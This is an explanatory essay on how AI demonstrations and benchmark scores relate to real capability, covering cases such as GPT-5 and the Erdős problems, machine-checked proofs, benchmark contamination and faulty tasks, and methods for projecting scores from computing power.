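In July 2020 Sharif Shameem typed a description of a page with the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Another of Shameem's demonstrations, which produced five coloured buttons, became one of the best known of GPT-3. Viewers did not learn how many descriptions had failed. Shameem wanted the tool, called Debuild, to let people with no technical training design websites, but also told Business Insider that it would increase the number of programmers, a more careful forecast than many viewers made.

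Nobody seems to have tested Debuild on a fixed set of descriptions at the time, so the best check is how later products performed. OpenAI launched Codex, a model for writing code, in August 2021. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, went on general release in June 2022. Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines to a programmer, which is much less than building a page for someone who can't program. Pinna and colleagues cite a study in which only 28.7% of Copilot's suggestions were directly usable. Copilot could still save time, because a programmer can reject a bad line in a few seconds.

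Some of the practical value arrived before the demonstration. The developer who wrote *Fun with GPT-3* in July 2020 had already been using TabNine, a code-completion tool that ran on GPT-2, for about a year and could no longer imagine working without it. Completing a line of code looks unimpressive, and few people outside programming noticed. A forecaster who relied on what was spreading online would have missed this earlier use.

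### Real but narrow: GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post.

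The confusion was about the word "open". Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI who had helped with the search, had written more carefully that the problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain that the label on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of that month, so it is not surprising that some had solutions that people had forgotten.

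The search itself was real and useful. Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature before the announcement, and others soon did the same. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column over the following months, mostly through such searches.

In January 2026, within three months of Bloom's correction, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. One had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). But the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another, number 728, "more or less autonomously", and he knew of no earlier solution. The problem was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. Tao also cautioned, as The Decoder reported, that many Erdős problems had been open for decades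 only because hardly anyone had tried them. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones by itself, or 0.6% of the total.

Weil's claim was false when he made it, but seven months later similar claims about more important problems were true. In May OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers. At about the same time, Liam Price, an amateur, solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. According to Physics World, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro, a model that anyone could pay to use, only the statement of the problem. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, later described the unit distance result and two others as "a watershed moment".

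### How long use took to follow

The gap between a demonstration and ordinary use depends heavily on what counts as use.

| Demonstration | Later use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 web-page code, July 2020 | Copilot on general release, June 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 web-page code, July 2020 | Claude Code widely available, May 2025 | 58 months |
| Gemini video, December 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers can talk about live video, December 2024 | 12 months |
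| Devin, March 2024 | On general sale, December 2024 | 9 months |
| Devin, March 2024 | Cognition reports 67% of pull requests merged, November 2025 | 20 months |
| Personal Siri, June 2024 | Still unreleased in June 2025 | More than 12 months |
| GPT-5 literature search, October 2025 | Already in use | None |

Devin went on sale almost a year before Cognition reported that customers were merging most of its work. For people who bought it in the first month, including the programmer at Liquid AI, the March 2024 benchmark score was a better guide to its performance than the videos were.

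The honesty of a demonstration was a poor predictor of how soon a product followed. A year after the staged Gemini video, a different company released a similar product. The real Siri took longer than that, as did the products that followed Shameem's mostly sound demonstrations. With so few cases, this could easily be chance. Still, a misleading demonstration is not enough evidence that the ability is far away, because other companies may be close to having it.

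### Proofs that a computer can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. That resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

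Like the Devin videos, these are successes that a company chose to announce, but both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Riemann proof passed its check in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. A proof that passes is correct no matter how many attempts it took. But it doesn't show how often the system fails, what it costs or how much people helped.

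OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the resources used. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

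OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They started it after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always behave smoothly and others to look for a disproof. About 100 agents then settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. In response, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used a coding agent to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

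This is much like what a good research supervisor does, and it probably mattered a great deal. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that a solution was within reach. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Scientific American reported that the two had spent about a year on the Euler equations, using an approach that two other mathematicians had devised. The parties dispute the credit, and OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before they released it.

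The result shows that such a system can do at least one thing that experts had failed to do for decades. It is not good evidence of what mathematicians can usually expect, because few have millions of dollars to spend on a problem, and in September nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. In October, OpenAI announced a broad range of further results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the first success was probably not just luck. But these results don't establish a success rate without a list of the problems the model failed to solve.

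*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports the previously missing failures for some weaker models. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance, and each of five models got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts cost roughly $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for results that would each deserve a paper in a good journal.

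Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded on all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but failed on all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. Its chance of success therefore varied widely between problems, so the 3% score doesn't give its chance of solving any particular one.

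Bloom picked these problems for their difficulty, so the scores understate what the models can do with easier research questions. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, is closer to everyday work. In October it tested five systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, allowing 24 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model more intensively, got nine right for $1,888. A system running on a freely downloadable model got none right.

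A mathematician who is stuck on a short, clearly stated problem can therefore get useful help for a few dollars, though somebody still has to check and edit the result. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and they judged the explanations generally weak. Both tests also start from a problem that somebody has already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right statement much harder than proving it.

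## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced successes of AI in mathematics as "a numerator without a denominator". A benchmark supplies the denominator, because testers using a fixed set of tasks must count failures as well as successes, and others can repeat the test on later models. But most people who quote a score want to know about a broader ability than those tasks cover, such as skill at mathematics or programming.

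### How four benchmarks work

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected the questions from free sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The tester gives the model up to five solved examples, then a question with four options, then the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score 89.8%, although they had to guess some of the figures behind that estimate. GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

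MATH requires the model to produce its own answer instead of choosing from a list. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has 12,500 problems from high-school contests, 5,000 of them set aside for testing. The model can write out its working, but the marking program compares only the final answer with the correct one, after allowing for differences of format such as 0.5 and 1/2. A model can therefore get full marks for a lucky guess after nonsensical working, or none for a sound argument with a slip in the last line. The best model in the original paper scored 6.9%.

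SWE-bench Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports and feature requests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and that 500 were kept. Both benchmarks mark a model's solution by running the project's own tests, which the model does not see.

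FrontierMath consists of original problems, most of them unpublished, that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The hardest make up Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model can run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It can use up to a million tokens, but once it has used 660,000, it must answer in its next message.

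### How far chance can move a score

Suppose that a benchmark's 500 tasks are a random sample from a very large pool, and that a model solves 80% of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = √0.00032, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The score on the whole pool would usually be within two standard errors, between about 76% and 84%. If two models each have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified could easily be luck. Because both models take the same 500 tasks, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Announcements seldom report which tasks each model solved,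 however.

The standard error of a score shrinks slowly as a test gets longer. It is about 0.4 points for GPT-3's score on all of MMLU, and 5 points for a score near 50% on one subject with 100 questions. The human scores on MATH come from only 20 problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 of them right, a score of 90% with an error of almost 7 points.

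Benchmarks are seldom random samples. Bloom chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of open conjectures, from 652 candidates based on how interesting and difficult he judged them to be. Seven of the problems concern the same kind of object, called a Sidon set, and he acknowledges that one new idea could conceivably solve all seven. The formula also doesn't account for errors that push scores in one direction, and adding questions of the same kind does not remove them.

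### Answers in the training data

Contamination was already a problem for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from its training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead searched for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and scored GPT-3 again without them. This removed more than half of the questions from a quarter of the benchmarks, but across all the benchmarks most scores hardly changed.

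Many of the matches were harmless. The search flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean questions. The researchers could not tell whether it had memorised some of the flagged questions or they were just easier.

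By 2026 there was more direct evidence of memorisation. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the repair, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The repair for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

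Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorisation on this scale could account for the whole rise, though earlier models may have benefited from memorisation too.

One remedy is to keep the questions private, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath. Another is to use open problems, which have no published solution to memorise. They also have no answer key, so models attempting FrontierMath Erdős have to submit proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. A model that finds a correct argument but cannot write it in Lean gets no credit, so the scores may understate its mathematical ability.

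### Faulty questions

OpenAI also examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests use a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report doesn't mention, so a good repair that uses a different name fails. In another, the report describes one fault, but the tests check for three repairs.

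If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already within 3 points of that. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks.

A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit, done largely with Claude, of 100 random tasks from the replacement. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the feature the model had to build. In one task, the tests accepted only a wrong answer, in which an operator meaning "is not one of" behaved like "is one of".

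OpenAI then ran its own audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates this to 8 July. By then the best score had risen to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Weak tests might explain most of those 10 points, since the reviewing engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also have passed unfair tests by guessing or remembering what the prompts left out.

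Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old version could therefore be used to rank models, but its scores understated their ability.

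### Saturation

Models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, in less than a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues knew this when they wrote that MMLU was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Two and a half years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the test, close to the estimated score for experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting. Models have neared the top score on other benchmarks even faster.

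| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.9%, September 2020 | 86.4%, March 2023 |
| MATH | 6.9%, early 2021 | 50%, June 2022 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48%, May 2026 | 98%, September 2026 |

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means about one miss, and the next model can improve by one problem at most. The rise since May looks bigger than it was, because the earlier score came from an older version in which 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

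A benchmark can also be too hard to show differences between models. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, all scored 25% or 26% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. Researchers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, which often has this problem. On FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models solved nothing, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Forecasters who project scores forward can use only the period when a benchmark is neither too hard nor saturated, which in recent cases has lasted less than a year.

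### Tuning, selective reporting and access to the questions

Developers can raise a score by preparing a model for the test. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. On Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU leaderboard, a fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 53.9%, ten points more than the same model scored when given only a few examples in its prompt. Preparation helped even more on MATH, where a tiny version of GPT-2 trained on millions of mathematics exercises scored 5.4%, almost as much as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 130 times its size.

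Practising on such exercises isn't cheating, and it presumably taught the model some mathematics. But the resulting score is a poor guide to how the model will do on a task nobody has prepared it for. MMLU was meant to prevent tuning by supplying only five practice questions per subject, to go in the prompt, but developers could still train on similar questions from elsewhere.

Selective reporting can make accurate scores misleading. If a new model is as good as the old one and both are tested on ten benchmarks, the new one will come out ahead on about five by chance. A developer who publishes only those five will appear to have made progress. Results also depend on what is counted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run by another team, whose agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. They found that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent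 had unambiguously resolved four. "Nine solved" and "four solved" are both defensible summaries, and readers can compare them only because the team published the 353. The list of problems and the scoring rule for FrontierMath Erdős are public before anyone tests a new model.

A model's developer may also have seen the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all except a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A developer could keep that promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would tend to raise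 the score.

The 50 problems allow only a weak check. Suppose a model scores about 25%. The standard error is about 6 points on the 50 problems and 3 points on the other 250, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is nearly 7 points. An unfair advantage of ten points on the problems OpenAI had seen could therefore be mistaken for chance variation.

### Differences in elicitation

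Elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time used to get a score, can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-3 got 37.7% on MMLU without solved examples, 6 points less than with them. The effect of an instruction can also change between generations of models. In 2021, models did worse on MATH when they wrote out their working before answering, but three years later OpenAI built its reasoning models on that technique.

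The 48% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 came from *AI co-mathematician*, a system of agents for mathematical research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, so the developers never saw them. However, the system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or model calls, while other entries generally had limits. Some of its lead over them may have come from this difference in limits.

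Testers may run a model with more reasoning time than users get. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had got its results with far longer reasoning time than it offered customers, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Such a score is good evidence of capability and may indicate what customers will get once computing is cheaper, but it overstates what they can do with the model now.

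The usual remedy is to give every model the same tools and budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom do by limiting spending and working time. Extra tools do not always help. In an earlier test on open conjectures about number sequences, giving agents helpers, a memory and a library of papers did not change their accuracy.

### Tasks unlike the work

Unlike most research mathematics, FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests this is the main reason a model could score well on the benchmark and still disappoint a mathematician who tried it on other problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the related objection that a correct final answer can come from memory or a shortcut. The makers of FrontierMath tried to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess, but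 a mathematician also needs the argument behind the answer.

At about the same time, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. People describe both as research-level mathematics, but the Erdős problems are much harder. Specialists have tried to solve many of them for decades, and a solution needs a formal proof. A forecaster who knew only the first score could have badly overestimated the second.

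The coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. The people who wrote the bug reports expected programmers to be able to ask them what they meant, and the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. That costs more than copying tasks from public projects, and tests of paid work graded by professionals cost even more.

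### The dispute over GPT-3's scores

When the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, the most prominent comparison used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned model, which had far fewer parameters, scored 89.0. With 32 examples of each task in its prompt, GPT-3 did slightly better than BERT-Large, an older model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. On one of the eight tasks, WiC, in which the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than random guessing.

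nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language software, called the paper disappointing. GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2, the post argued, and it did "just okay" on SuperGLUE. The researchers had spent most of their effort on standard benchmarks, though more interesting tests were available. They gave GPT-3 the meaning of an invented word and asked for a sentence that used it, for example, and all five of the sentences it wrote were at least plausible, but they never ran a larger trial. In practice, nostalgebraist had found that a few days spent preparing examples for fine-tuning beat anything that could be done without them.

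Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the important result was a successful prediction. The GPT-2 paper had suggested that larger models of the same design would become more capable and more general, and a larger model now had. People who took this view cared less that specialised models were ahead on particular tests than that one model could attempt all of them without retraining.

The two readings had different implications for later models. In the comments, nostalgebraist argued that the curve was almost flat at the largest GPT-3 on many tasks, so the gap to fine-tuned models was unlikely to close, and that people who wanted a tool would always prefer fine-tuning. Another commenter, dxu, pointed to tasks on which the smaller models had improved little or not at all and the largest did much better, which suggested that larger models might bring more such jumps. After looking at the graphs again,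 nostalgebraist thought these jumps were indistinguishable from noise.

MMLU provided a better test four months later. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance and the largest scored 43.9%. The standard error was 0.4 points, so the jump was not noise, and it supports dxu's reading at least on this benchmark. The WiC score depended partly on the prompt, and a user named Matt Brockman closed about half of the gap by changing it.

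The prediction that the gap would persist also did badly. By 2022, Gopher (60.0%) and Chinchilla (67.5%) had passed the fine-tuned GPT-3's 53.9% on MMLU with only a few examples in their prompts. This shows that a general model could soon overtake an older one prepared for the test. It does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because the models were different and fine-tuning might have improved the newer ones too. GPT-4 then came close to the expert estimate.

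Model size was one of several things that had to improve, but some enthusiasts wrongly believed it was enough. One commenter thought that progress to complex algebra was inevitable "with nothing but more parameters". Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. On MATH, the full GPT-3, given a few examples, did slightly worse than the tiny GPT-2.

nostalgebraist later still endorsed most of the post's criticism, including that the benchmarks were a poor way to find out what GPT-3 could do. But the post had treated prompting as a research exercise, and nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI's decision to sell access to a model that customers would control through prompts "blindsided me". The SuperGLUE comparison had left out the work of preparing a separate model for each task, which GPT-3's customers could avoid. OpenAI still used fine-tuning itself, training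 later versions of GPT-3 on examples from its contractors, so customers could benefit without preparing their own examples.

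## Projecting benchmark scores onto future models

The simplest way to predict what next year's models will score is to plot the record score at each date and extend the line. On SWE-bench, the record rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to Devin's 13.86% in March 2024, or about 2.4 percentage points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in March 2027 and then passes it, which no score can do. It also treats every percentage point as the same amount of progress.

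### Percentage points and log-odds

A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark has doubled the number of tasks it can do. A model that goes from 10% to 12% has gained the same two points, but it can do only a fifth more tasks than before. Forecasters therefore often convert scores to log-odds. If a model solves a share *p* of the tasks, then

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores have negative log-odds and higher scores have positive ones, with no limit in either direction.

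| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can extend a straight line in log-odds and convert each value *x* back to a score with the logistic function,

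*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*),

which has an S-shaped graph. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in a year. A straight line in percentage points gives 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three years, while a straight line in log-odds gives 36%, 56% and 74%.

The S-curve suits a benchmark with a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, because a steadily improving model gains slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but guessing can raise the floor and faulty questions can lower the ceiling. Forecasters correct for this by measuring how far a score has moved from the floor to the ceiling. For example, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is about a quarter of the way from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%.

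An S-curve is hardest to fit before the scores begin to level off, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Until then, curves that bend in very different places can fit the data about equally well.

### From computing power to a score

Another method starts from computing power, which developers can buy and plan for. The forecaster estimates how well a model trained with a given amount of computing power will predict text, then uses that to estimate the model's benchmark score.

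Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss on text it did not train on. At each position in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these values, so a lower loss means better prediction.

The loss falls quite regularly as models and their training texts grow. Researchers call a formula for this a scaling law. The one that DeepMind published with Chinchilla in 2022 is

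loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. No amount of training removes the 1.69, because text is never completely predictable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which makes the other two terms 0.06 and 0.25. For PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, they are 0.04 and 0.19. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so PaLM needed roughly eight times as much computing as GPT-3.

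### Finnveden's projection from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) applied this method to the scores that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each score to run from random guessing to an estimated maximum, and plotted the results against the logarithm of the loss. Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored roughly as a forecaster would have predicted from the smaller versions. Finnveden then extrapolated the results using both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred the S-curves as a middle estimate.

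The projection depended on several assumptions:

- Two models with the same loss get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less.
- OpenAI's scaling laws from 2020 hold for much larger models. Two of them contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so Finnveden had to choose between them.
- Developers can find enough text.
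- Finnveden's estimates of the maximum scores are about right. The one for translation was, by Finnveden's own account, somewhat arbitrary.

Finnveden concluded that nearly perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computing, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. They would be more likely than not only with 100,000 to a million times more, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Finnveden roughly guessed that this cost would fall to between $10 billion and $100 billion after allowing for better software and a possible shortage of text, and that cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might lower it to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

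Finnveden also predicted that a model with nearly perfect scores would be more than good enough to automate customer service, much of a personal assistant's work and research chores such as finding citations, though putting this into practice could take years. Such a model probably could not automate most of the economy, Finnveden thought. These predictions were not extrapolated from the curves, since none of the benchmarks tested models on this kind of work. Finnveden warned that models often solve benchmarks surprisingly early by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, but thought this would be unlikely to explain one model doing well on almost all of them with at most 100 examples of each.

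Price was another limit. If the cost of running a model rose in proportion to its size, a large enough model would cost one cent per word, about as much as a person who earns $10 an hour and reads or writes 15 words a minute. Finnveden expected better hardware and algorithms to keep the price below that.

In April 2022, Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared PaLM's scores with the curves projected from GPT-3. PaLM was on trend on average, doing better than projected on SuperGLUE and worse on question answering and passage completion. But the average depended on an arbitrary weighting of the benchmarks. Training methods had also improved since 2020, so PaLM arguably underperformed by only matching a projection based on that year's methods.

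In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, using curves also fitted to PaLM's results. Google had not published PaLM-2's size, so Finnveden used leaked figures to make a low and a high estimate of its training compute, the high one more than three times the low. PaLM-2's average score fell between the scores the trend projected for the two estimates, a fairly easy test to pass with a range that wide. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the projection on school science questions, matched it on everyday events, and fell short on pronouns and on reading questions that involve arithmetic. Its average was on trend, but its scores were close to the maximum, where different curves give similar projections.

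The checks supported the link between computing and average scores. They could not test a forecast of timing, because Finnveden had not predicted when anyone would spend the money. A company that knows its next computing budget can use such a projection directly, but an outsider must also forecast the budget.

### Epoch AI's back-test

A back-test uses the earlier part of a record to forecast the later part, then compares the forecast with the actual results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 models of 11 designs, whose training compute varied by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, fitted an S-curve relating loss to benchmark scores for the weaker models, and used the curve to predict the stronger models' scores. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large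 collection of varied language tasks.

Epoch AI predicted overall scores for models with up to ten times more computing, with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. A six-point error is small for a score near 50%, but it makes a forecast much less useful near 100%. If the projection is 90% and the true score is 96%, the model fails less than half as often as predicted.

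Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had far larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. Averaging helps because an overestimate on one task can cancel an underestimate on another. If 25 tasks each had an independent error of 10 points, their average would have an error of 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. Real errors cancel less completely, since a new training method can improve scores on many tasks at once. Even so, a forecaster who needs to know about one task, such as fixing bugs, should expect an error larger than 6 points.

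The method worked badly when every model in the sample still scored near the bottom of the scale, because steep rises were hard to foresee from weak models alone. It was therefore least useful for predicting abilities that no model had yet begun to show.

### Abilities that seem to appear abruptly

GPT-3's scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling letters did not improve with size among the smallest versions of the model, then rose steeply among larger ones. If many abilities appear this way, a new model could do something important that its predecessor showed no sign of being able to do.

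The best-known reply is that the metric causes the jump. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit sums and gives credit only when every digit is right. Suppose also that mistakes in different digits are independent, and that the odds of getting each digit right quadruple with every new model, which is steady progress in log-odds.

| Model | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
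|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 80% | 11% |
| Third | 94% | 55% |
| Fourth | 98.5% | 86% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the first model could not add and that the third had suddenly learned how. Counting correct digits would have shown the progress earlier. Multiple-choice tests can hide progress similarly. The probability a model gives the right option may rise slowly, but the model gets no credit until that probability passes the others, and then it gets full credit.

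This reply convincingly explains many jumps in scores, and it suggests recording partial credit or the probability of the right answer. But a customer who wants a sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the jump from 11% to 55% is a real improvement for that customer, whatever its cause. Showing that a metric can create a jump also does not rule out an abrupt change in how a model works.

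Large gaps in size between the models tested can also make a rise in scores look steeper. GPT-3 had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest version, so its apparent jump on MMLU may have been a gradual rise across intermediate sizes that nobody trained. Epoch AI found that some tasks that looked unpredictable in studies of a few models became partly predictable when more models were included. Finnveden suggested that scores on arithmetic and unscrambling rose quickly because these are narrow tasks with a trick to learn, and that ability over a broad range of work should rise more smoothly. The back-test's better results on averages fit that view.

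### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly for long projections. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = logistic function of *α* × (*C* − *D*),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts all of these numbers together until the formula reproduces the recorded scores as closely as possible.

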